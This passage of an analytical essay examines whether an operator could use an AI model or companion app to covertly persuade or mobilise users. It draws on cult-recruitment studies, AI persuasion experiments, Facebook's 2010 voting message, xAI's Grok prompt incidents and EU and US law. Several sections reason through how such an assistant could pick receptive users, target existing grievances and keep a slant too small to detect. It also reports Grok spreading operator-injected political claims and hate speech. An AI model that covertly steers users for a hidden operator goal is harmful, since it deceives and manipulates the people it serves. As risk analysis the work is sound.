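A later version of the theory concerns the people who stay. The sociologist Zablocki (2005) uses "brainwashing" for a process that makes existing converts so attached to a group's worldview that leaving becomes very hard. He dismisses claims about the loss of free will as untestable, and he thinks some people are immune. Barker's 90% who never joined therefore don't contradict his theory. The joiners who left within two years are harder for it to explain, and the critic Dick Anthony pointed out that Zablocki had acknowledged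 having no evidence that the most controlling groups lose members more slowly than others. Still, a process that retained only a few people could be very important to someone who needed those people.

### From membership to murder

Even lasting membership seldom leads to violence. Newcombe notes in *Lessons from cults and sectarian groups* that only a small proportion of cults have ever been violent. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese group that believed the end of the world was near, is the best-known exception. In March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

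Aum had roughly 10,000 followers in Japan at the time. Five men released the sarin on five trains and five others served as their drivers, so about one follower in a thousand carried out the attack. Others planned it or made the sarin, but even if they numbered a few dozen, more than 99% of members had no part in it. Most knew nothing about the plan. The founder, Shoko Asahara, and his lieutenants chose the attackers from an inner circle of people who had given up their former lives and knew one another.

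Many of the others left afterwards, but about 1,500 people were still affiliated with the group when psychiatrists began to give up trying to rescue members, according to *Geopolitical Mission Strategy*. So people can keep holding a belief after a mass murder is committed in its name, and the great majority of believers may never hurt anyone.

The case makes low conversion rates less reassuring. A blockade needs thousands of people, but the subway attack needed only ten. Those ten were dangerous because they belonged to an organization with money, trained chemists, a laboratory and a leader who could give orders face to face. An assistant might find ten willing strangers among its users, but it would find it much harder to make them a team without letting them meet.

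### What an assistant could copy

Attention is the easiest part of the church's method for an assistant to match. A workshop needed members to sit with each guest all weekend, while an assistant can give close attention to millions of people at once, at any hour. Both the early American study and the British one suggest that attention matters, though the workshops show that flattery alone does not keep people for long. Lofland and Stark's converts needed a real attachment. Users of some assistants have formed one, for example to the chatbot personas that talked about the Spiral. But Miss Lee's followers could see that she had come from Korea to spread the doctrine and led the group full-time. An assistant has nothing to give up, so it may be less convincing when it asks a user to make a sacrifice.

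An assistant could also be more patient than a human recruiter. It took 11 months to persuade the German immigrant's sister, and few recruiters can spend that long on one person. An assistant could also wait for a turning point, since a user who loses a job or a marriage may well mention it that evening. Recruiters had to meet people at the right time by luck.

Selection could make an even larger difference. The church approached strangers in the street because it could not tell which of them were looking for a new faith, whereas an assistant that remembers months of conversation might have a good idea. Barker's results suggest that a controller who simply picked the loneliest users would often pick badly, though this may be less true for a companion app than for a church. Someone who could not bear a crowded house and long days of selling flowers might happily talk to a chatbot for years,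 but might never do anything else for the cause.

Outside ties are harder to judge. A convert who moved into a church house saw mainly other converts, while a user at home still has a spouse and colleagues. But the student's wife could pull him back only because she knew what was happening. If he had been talking to an AI assistant on his phone while she slept, she might not have found out until he had made up his mind.

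The assistant's greatest weakness as a recruiter is that it cannot surround the user with committed people. In Lofland and Stark's account, living among such people turned belief into action. When one convert began to waver, others steadied her, and every conversation in the house came back to the work still to be done. An assistant could talk to a user just as often, but the user would still be the only person there. It could introduce users to each other, but then they could compare what it had told them.

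Controlling the surroundings mattered less for recruitment than is commonly believed. Most guests went home after two days in a setting the church had arranged entirely for them. Shared ritual appears to have mattered even less at that stage, since the workshops Barker studied contained little of it. Rituals may matter more for keeping members than for recruiting them, but these studies did not isolate their effect.

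### A tiny share of a very large number

The Unification Church stayed small because its recruiters could meet only a limited number of people. It kept one in 2,500 of the people it approached in the street as full-time followers. At that rate, an assistant with ten million users would have 4,000 followers, and one with 600 million would have 240,000, many times more than the church ever had in the United States.

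That rate could be too high or too low for an assistant. An assistant lacks the church's shared houses, so it would probably be worse at persuading people to give up everything. But most schemes would ask for much less, such as blocking a road for a morning, which would raise the rate. The church also lost most of the people it approached before they had heard much of its message. An assistant's users are already listening, although they came for help with a spreadsheet or a recipe, not to find a cause.

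Having more followers would not make them easier to use. Four thousand people spread over a country may amount to a handful in each town, too few to fill a street unless they travel. If they left as fast as Barker's joiners, more than half would be gone within two years, so a controller waiting for the right moment would have to keep recruiting. For every person won over, 2,499 others would have heard at least the beginning of the pitch and turned it down. People who turned away a church member in the street had no record of the exchange, but an assistant's users would often still have the conversation on their phones. Choosing targets carefully would reduce the number of these witnesses, but an assistant would have to be extraordinarily good at it to leave none.

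## Experiments on whether a chatbot can change minds and prompt action

Experiments with chatbots can assign participants to groups at random, which the studies of the Unification Church did not do. Some participants talk with a chatbot that argues for something, while the rest have a neutral conversation or receive no persuasion, and researchers then compare the two groups. The results are evidence about two of the six conditions, whether the assistant can change beliefs and whether people move from belief to action that requires sacrifice.

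### Nine minutes of argument

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments included 76,977 UK adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. The conversations covered 707 issues, so the result doesn't depend on one topic on which people were easy to persuade. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

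Under average conditions, participants ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the chatbot's position than the control group did. This figure measures movement along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

Holding a conversation seems to have made the model more persuasive. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them about three points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* experiments are probably the better guide, because they were large enough to detect a three-point difference reliably.

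Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power makes it only 1.6 points more persuasive. But two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Only the later stages of their training were different, and OpenAI presumably wasn't trying to make the newer one more politically persuasive.

Training models to persuade also made them more persuasive, at least the weaker ones. The researchers built a second model to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion, and used it to choose among the replies. This made open models, whose weights anyone can download, 2.3 points more persuasive, but added less than one point for the leading commercial models. It also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a persuasive assistant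 without relying on a leading laboratory's model, or on a supplier who might notice how they were using it.

The researchers also varied the prompt, the model's written instructions on how to argue. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some well-known political campaign techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive.

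Personalization, a public worry since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one. This is slightly less reassuring than it sounds, because the models in the experiment had at most a participant's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and nine facts such as age and party, while an assistant with memory might have a year of someone's conversations. Still, nothing in these results suggests that changing people's minds depends mainly on knowing them well.

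### Many claims, some of them false

The number of checkable claims a model made was the best predictor of persuasion. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise.

Those claims were also less reliable. Across the whole experiment, 81% of claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts. The researchers estimated that a model with every advantage at once would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.1 if they had disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be false.

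The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up its information, it said more false things but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff worked on the study, suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of good ones and start using worse ones.

The assistant in the power line case could therefore probably keep to its one-sided truths and lose little of its power.

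Researchers still disagree about how general the effect of facts is. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven models the same instruction to use information and found no overall benefit. The instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect. They also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten kinds of argument. Citing named sources and numbers had no detectable link to how far people's views moved, while suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest link. But as they acknowledge, a chatbot may make such suggestions mostly to people who already seem to be changing their minds. They tested only two issues, both long debated in the United States, and facts may persuade less when people have heard most of them before.

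### Compared with advertisements and professionals

Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with video advertisements, which campaigns already buy. In August 2025 they showed some Americans a video of 30 to 60 seconds arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants discussed the same proposal with one of four models. The video raised the share of people supporting the proposal by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. A technical fault left the advertisement on the minimum wage blank, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect by adjusting a result from an earlier experiment. The chatbots shifted opinion on the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. A second round in November tested newer models but did not include a new advertisement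 for comparison.

These percentages count anyone who moved from neutral to mild support as a supporter, so they make the change in opinion look larger than it was. The chatbots also had more time than the videos. A typical conversation contained about 600 words from the chatbot, several times as many as a person could speak in a one-minute video. A campaign that could hold people's attention for that long might get larger effects from video too.

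Across the two rounds, a model refused to argue its assigned side in only one conversation. As of late 2025, the leading companies' models would take either side of a political argument when an operator told them to.

Voters choosing a president were harder to persuade. In an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans discuss the 2024 election with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations shifted preferences by two or three points on a 100-point scale. David Rand, who worked on this study and the one in *Science*, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though well above what he would expect from campaign advertisements. Shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and they reached double figures in Massachusetts,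 where the chatbot discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs.

This is probably because most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump, while few had done so about psychedelics. If so, an obscure local matter such as a planned power line would be a promising subject for a manipulator. According to Nature Asia (2025), Lin's participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, yet their opinions still shifted.

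*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the topics and had eight paid hours to prepare, and the best could earn up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. Their views shifted by 8.3 points after talking to a debater and by 4.6 points more than that after talking to an AI. No individual human was more persuasive than the AI average.

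The advantage came largely from speed. The debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the models produced nearly 300 in under a second. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies, the models only tied with debaters who had received further coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing errors. Their suspicion that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

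The hypothetical companion app persuaded one user in ten over six months. That assumption is not far-fetched given how much people's views change immediately after a conversation, but it is harder to defend over the full six months.

### How quickly it wore off

| What the chatbot tried to change | Right after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on policy in the UK, with GPT-4o | About 9 points | 36–42% of the effect left after one month |
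| Preference for a US presidential candidate | 2–3 points | About a third of the effect left after one month |
| Opinions on ten UK policies, with newer models | 12.9 points | 1.9 points left after 5 to 10 months |
| Donations to charity from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | No detectable effect on a new donation after about 4.5 months |

The third row comes from September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the people who had talked to the debaters, canvassers and models. The effect of talking to a human was no longer detectable. The AI's effect had shrunk by about six-sevenths but was still detectable, which suggests that people had not simply been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

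Nearly all these people had only one session of argument on the subject, lasting a few minutes. An assistant that someone uses daily could return to the subject every week. None of these studies tested whether that would sustain or increase the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues name it as a question for future work. The effect might grow with repetition, stall once the user has heard the best arguments, or reverse if the user gets tired of the subject. This is probably the largest gap in the evidence on a chatbot's power to change beliefs.

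A controller could also succeed without changing people's beliefs permanently. If people need to act only once, the assistant can try to persuade them shortly beforehand.

### Real names on real petitions

People give up nothing when they rate an opinion on a scale. To test whether chatbots can get them to act, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 adults in the UK to sign real petitions and give money to the organizations behind them. The causes included nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and police use of facial recognition.

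The models had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim. After the conversation, participants who wanted to sign had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization. Only those who completed every step counted as signing. A control group talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling and then got the same chance to sign.

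The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second study used newer models, some different petitions and instructions written to produce action, so it isn't clear which of these changes caused the larger increase.

The chatbots had less effect on giving and raising money. Participants in the first study gave the organization about eight pence more of their bonus than the control group. They could also raise three pence for it with each click on the screen, up to 100 clicks. The conversation added 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty. Clicking is tedious but not dangerous, so this result is weak evidence about risky action. But clicking was the only task that required sustained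 effort, and the chatbots barely affected it.

### Changing a mind and getting a signature

Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it collected. In their first study, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the second, which compared eight persuasive strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

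The clearest example of the split between changing opinions and prompting action was the instruction to use facts about the issue. It was among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at producing signatures, though it still added 16.2 points. Letting the model choose freely among the other strategies produced the most signatures, adding 23.7 points. The choice of strategy mattered less than whether the person had the conversation at all.

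These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that a person's opinion has no bearing on whether that person signs. They also rest on very few data points. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. The safer conclusion is that ranking chatbots by their effect on opinions is a poor guide to their effect on behavior. Most research on AI persuasion has ranked them only by their effect on opinions.

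### Why supporters signed

The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing rose mostly among those who had. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether supporters' opinions changed less only because they were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

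Someone who strongly opposes a petition may soften considerably in seven minutes with a chatbot and still not want to sign it. A supporter already wants to sign, but may never have come across the petition or got round to signing it. The chatbot gives that person the chance to sign and encourages them to do it. Political scientists call this mobilization, as distinct from persuasion.

Finding a grievance is therefore a more efficient way to mobilize people than creating one. Heart of Texas exploited existing grievances, but its staff could target only an audience they had gathered around a theme. An assistant's users may tell it what they are angry about and whom they blame. Personalization did little to improve the arguments in the *Science* experiments, but the same knowledge about users could be very useful for choosing whom to approach.

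Suppose half a million of the companion app's ten million users already resent the power line. At 197 extra signatures per 1,000 conversations, the assistant could add nearly 100,000 names to a petition against the line without changing anyone's opinion. It would not need to make one-sided claims for six months, and it could leave the other 9.5 million users alone, which would leave far fewer people with an odd conversation to show a journalist.

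The same calculation can't be applied to a blockade. Most people with radical ideas never act, probably for reasons other than the lack of a reminder. They may fear prison, have nobody to go with, or think that violence is justified in general but not for them. Sympathy for pigs is also very different from a grievance, and the researchers sorted people by how much they supported a petition rather than by how angry they were.

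### Outside the laboratory

Researchers paid all these participants. Most people don't set aside ten minutes to debate electoral reform with a chatbot, and a chatbot cannot persuade someone who never replies. Ben Tappin, one of the leaders of the *Science* study, makes this point in his essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, arguing that the number of people a message reaches deserves at least as much attention as its effect on each of them.

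A 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court offers a rough test. A political group used a chatbot to text undecided voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, one of the candidates. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received the messages and just over 10,000 responded, which is fewer than one in a hundred. Even if each of those conversations had worked as well as the ones about petitions, the chatbot would have prompted about 2,000 actions, or fewer than two for every 1,000 people it contacted. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Taylor won by a large margin, but nothing shows that the chatbot contributed to the win.

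Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the UK to judge descriptions of campaign contacts. Participants found a contact less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, if its stated purpose was to persuade them. They also judged it more harshly if an AI would be doing the talking. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short, general warning before the conversation gave people some protection against being persuaded.

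Some of these obstacles would do little to protect people who already use an assistant every day. The difficulty of reaching people is the weakest objection, since users start the conversations themselves and nobody has to pay them. Public dislike is not much of an obstacle either, since it depends on people knowing that someone is trying to persuade them. An operator with a hidden goal would not announce it and would be unlikely to show its users a warning.

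People rarely seek out political argument, which would still limit a covert assistant. Participants in the experiments had agreed to discuss an issue, whereas someone asking for a soup recipe would find three hundred words on power lines strange. The assistant could wait until the user raised a related subject, which might take weeks, or steer the conversation there and risk being noticed. Either way, it would probably have to make fewer claims at a time, and a high density of claims was most effective in the *Science* experiments. A companion app would have more openings than an assistant used for spreadsheets, because its users come to talk about whatever is on their minds.

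The persuaders in these studies were also strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. No one has tested whether a familiar assistant would have the same advantage, but Lofland and Stark's converts grew fond of members before they accepted the doctrine, which suggests that it might.

Daily use doesn't answer the objection that these experiments asked little of participants. A signature takes a minute, and the donations came out of a small bonus the researchers had just given them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that these actions were relatively undemanding and that the results may not extend to more serious ones. No one in these experiments checked whether participants went on to vote, as researchers did in Facebook's 2010 turnout experiment.

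None of these studies measured violence or radicalization, whether of opinion or action. Signing a petition is legal activism, one level above doing nothing on McCauley and Moskalenko's action pyramid, and participants signed alone, at home, and at no personal risk. An experiment on the higher levels would have to encourage people to break the law, which no ethics committee is likely to approve.

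## Facebook's 2010 voting message and xAI's changes to Grok in 2025

On November 2, 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook ran an experiment on every adult American who opened the site, about 61 million people. None of them had volunteered, whereas participants in the petition experiments had been paid. Researchers then checked public records to see who had voted.

In 2025, changes to the instructions for xAI's AI assistant, Grok, altered its replies to users worldwide within hours. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of those replies, which were offensive, while the effect of Facebook's harmless message is known fairly precisely. In both cases, a decision or a mistake inside one company reached a huge audience in less than a day.

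### Sixty-one million people and one message

*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Facebook randomly assigned people to three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their feed that encouraged them to vote. It had a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had clicked it, and photos of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 people saw the same message without the photos, and another 613,000 saw no message.

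The researchers matched 6.3 million users to voter records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with photos than among people who saw nothing, or roughly one extra voter for every 250 people. The message without photos had no measurable effect.

Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly brought out about 60,000 voters. The calculation starts with 0.39% of 6.3 million, which is about 25,000. The voter records covered only about 40% of registered voters, so the national figure is about two and a half times as large. The estimate leaves out any effect on people whose names didn't match a record.

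A further 280,000 people voted because a close friend had seen the message, bringing the total to 340,000 extra votes. Close friends were the people a user interacted with most on Facebook, about ten for the average user. Other Facebook friends had no detectable influence on voting. Bond and colleagues think some of the influence may have passed between friends face to face, where Facebook could not observe it.

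An assistant has no photos of friends to show, and Facebook's message failed without them. A conversation probably has more effect than a banner, though, since chatbots did get signatures from people who were home alone. Facebook's message also affected how many of the users' friends voted, so an assistant might influence people who have never used it, through those who have.

The 0.39-point estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from less than 0.1 to about 0.7 points. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, with 15 million matched users. A plain comparison gave an effect of 0.17 points, which could have been due to chance. Adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010 raised the estimate to 0.24 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. The paper estimates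 that the message produced 90,000 votes directly and 180,000 through friends. Facebook employees co-wrote both papers, and nobody could have run either experiment without the company.

### A reminder for one side only

Facebook chose at random who would not see the message. In The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain asked what would happen if it chose by politics instead. Suppose Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prefers one candidate. The pages people "like" are a good indication of how they vote, so he shows the reminder only to people likely to support that candidate. Zittrain calls this digital gerrymandering. It could help the candidate without false statements or changing anyone's mind.

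A rough calculation suggests that this could matter in a close election. Florida has about 6% of the US population, so its share of 340,000 extra votes would be about 20,000. If only half the users saw the reminder, that might leave 10,000, nearly 20 times the 537-vote margin by which George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, in 2000. The real gain would be smaller, because some guesses about people's politics would be wrong and some of their friends would vote the other way.

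Zittrain thought the main protection was that users would leave a company that betrayed them. But the people with the most reason to complain would be those who never got the reminder, and they could not know it existed, because a personalized feed has no normal version to compare it with. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages*, a study of messages sent only to selected users, includes two screenshots of Google's home page from October 27, 2020, one with a vote reminder and one without. The difference may well be innocent, such as a reminder that had not yet reached everyone, but a user looking at either page could not have told whether it was.

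No evidence has emerged that Facebook ever did what Zittrain imagined. In 2014, however, Facebook published a study in which it had removed some emotional posts from people's feeds without their knowledge and found that their own language changed. According to *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, no major technology platform is known to have admitted to anything similar since. The companies may have stopped, or they may have learned from the criticism not to publish.

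An assistant would be well suited to Zittrain's scheme because it often knows which side a user is on. It could remind one candidate's supporters that the election is on Tuesday and not mention it to anyone else. A person checking those conversations one at a time would see only harmless reminders to vote.

### What xAI changed, by its own account

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok as a private chatbot and as an account on X, Musk's social network, where anyone can tag it in a post and get a public reply. In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company withdrew the instruction.

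The next change was much more noticeable. On May 14, Grok's public replies began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk had often promoted, regardless of the question. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast got such a reply after asking about a player's statistics. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck got one when she posted a photo from a dog show and asked whether it was true. The reply to her described the claim as "highly controversial" and then set out the arguments for it.

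xAI explained itself late the following day, in a statement that VentureBeat reprints. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok account on X, which told it to give a specific response on a political topic. That person had got round the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or release the altered text. The replies lasted a few hours, by 404 Media's account, and xAI deleted them. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers at all hours.

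Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 that had accidentally restored some old instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok joined in when a thread contained hate speech. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress complained that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

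The update was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and suspended Grok's public account that evening. People could still talk to Grok in private, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company said it had removed the outdated code and restructured the entire system, and it published the new prompt.

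To find out which lines of Grok's prompt were responsible, xAI had to remove instructions and see what changed. It evidently didn't know how the prompt would affect the model. This unpredictability makes a subtle slant hard to produce, since a clumsy instruction may have effects nobody intended. An operator could reduce the risk by first testing different wordings on small groups of users, much as Facebook tested its message with and without photos.

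Another slant discovered that July may have arisen without any instruction. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) recounts how the programmer Simon Willison found that the new Grok 4 quietly looked up Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects. In an explanation Willison quotes, xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. If xAI's account is right, an assistant can end up following its owner's politics because it can identify its owner.

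However, Musk's control over Grok is far from complete. Grok for a time praised him as smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, according to Novak (2026) in *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*. But in November 2026 it publicly criticized him for the people he was associating with on X, according to Landymore (2026) in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi*.

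### Why people noticed within hours

Grok's replies in May and July were public, so anyone could read and share them. In its first statement on the July replies, xAI credited the "millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The May replies were also absurdly out of place, and the July ones were shocking. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan, Maginative (2025) reports.

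Golbeck told the Associated Press she thought someone had written the May answer into Grok and "made a mistake", so that it came up far more often than intended (Newsday, 2025). This is a guess, but if she is right, the change could have worked had it been made properly. If Grok had given its new answer only to people who asked about South Africa, the replies would have looked like an opinion. Some users would have objected, as users of every assistant do, and it might have taken weeks to establish that anything had changed.

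The companion app in the invented power line case would lack the features that exposed Grok, because its conversations are private, its users expect it to talk about their worries, and a remark about health risks is not shocking. If the assistant went from mentioning those risks in 50% of its conversations about the line to mentioning them in 60%, someone comparing the two versions would need about 400 conversations from each to be reasonably sure of finding the difference, and no user has that many. If the owner applied the change only to users who already distrusted officials, even an investigator who opened new accounts and asked the right questions might get the ordinary answers.

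*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a test from October 2026 in which a team called Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American election contests. Convovo asked each model about each contest three times and collected 2,874 answers. When the models named a candidate from one of the two main parties, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. A voter who asked about one contest would have got a name and some reasons, but could not have seen even a slant this large, because it appears only when someone compares hundreds of answers.

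The slants may have come from training or from what the models found online, and they don't show that either company set out to favor a party, though a voter couldn't tell a deliberate slant from an accidental one. Convovo reached the models through the companies' developer APIs, let them search the web, and told them not to avoid the question. When it turned off the search and listed the candidates by name and party, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 contests. Both companies' own chat apps refused the original question. But McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that people do ask such questions and that chatbots do recommend candidates to them.

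### Published prompts and employees who object

If an operator publishes its system prompt, outsiders can look for instructions like the one about Musk and Trump. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compares eight big companies, of which only Anthropic and xAI published prompts for their leading assistants in late 2025. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the tools its model can use, and they did not apply to products that other businesses built on the model.

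Publishing prompts also works only if the publisher is honest and careful. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line xAI blamed for the July replies did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He thought this was because xAI updated the public copy by hand. An operator could also deliberately publish one prompt and use another. And a slant that comes from training won't appear in any prompt. This is one reason Renée DiResta, who studies online propaganda, has called for companies to disclose manual changes to a model's behavior and to keep records that others can check. Even complete openness has limits. The social network Gab deliberately gives its assistant, Arya, a political slant, and its users may like it for that reason.

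Employees are in a better position than outsiders to notice a secret instruction, but at xAI they don't seem to have noticed in time. Babuschkin said that one employee made the February change, and the person behind the May change avoided the review that might have stopped it. In both cases the public raised the alarm. Employees who do object may be ignored. In a lawsuit over sexual images of real children that Grok allegedly made, New Mexico accuses Musk and his companies of ignoring warnings from staff, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026). No court has yet ruled on that accusation.

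An employee who goes to the authorities has some legal protection, but it covers this threat poorly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk mainly as mass casualties or enormous damage from weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that commit serious crimes or escape control. A slanted companion app would not qualify. Its maker may also be too small for the act to apply, and may have so few engineers, perhaps three, that colleagues could easily identify whoever reported it.

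### Rules that developers set for other businesses

A business that rents a model has to accept the developer's terms. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, forbid manipulation, political campaigning and election interference. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, lets a business restrict Claude or give it a persona, but not turn it against the users it is talking to. A developer that finds a breach can cut off the business's access and stop its assistant from working the same day, which is faster than any regulator can act.

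The developer first has to find the breach in the traffic of a great many customers. It can also try to train the model to refuse, but the leading models almost never refused when Chen, Kalla and Le told them to argue one side of a political issue. Openly arguing for a policy is not manipulation, so this doesn't prove that the models would have deceived a user on request. The rules also don't restrain a business that runs an open model on its own machines, or the companies behind the largest assistants, which supply their own models and can rewrite a policy they have broken.

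### What the law forbids

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning covert mass manipulation outright. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique does this by appreciably weakening people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

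The owner of the companion app would probably be in breach of Article 5 if his users were in the EU. He had his assistant tell people that officials were hiding a danger, and some of those people took bolt cutters to a building site. Zittrain's reminder would probably not be covered, because it deceives nobody and it is hard to say which voter it harmed. An assistant that made only true but one-sided statements would be a borderline case. A regulator would have to show that the statements amounted to a manipulative technique and that people would have decided differently without them, which might require a controlled comparison that only the operator can run. Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and it is unclear whether loneliness counts.

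The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most powerful models must assess. It describes this risk partly as the distortion of beliefs or behavior across large populations. Developers who sign the code also agree to include the system prompt in a report on each model, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The report goes to the EU's AI Office and doesn't have to be made public.

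Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code also covers what a model might do in general, while the danger in the power line case comes from one operator's instructions to the model. A small company that rents a model is not a signatory, and no one's report includes its system prompt.

Laws on companion chatbots do apply to small operators, but legislators wrote them to address other harms. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion chatbot to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule on suicide, requires disclosure that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might mistake it for one, and adds protections for children. It also lets people injured by a violation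 sue the operator.

The power line owner could obey both laws. His users know that they are talking to software but not that its owner wants something from them, and neither law requires him to tell them. A duty to disclose such aims might help, since a short warning gave people some protection in the persuasion experiments, but only honest operators would be sure to comply.

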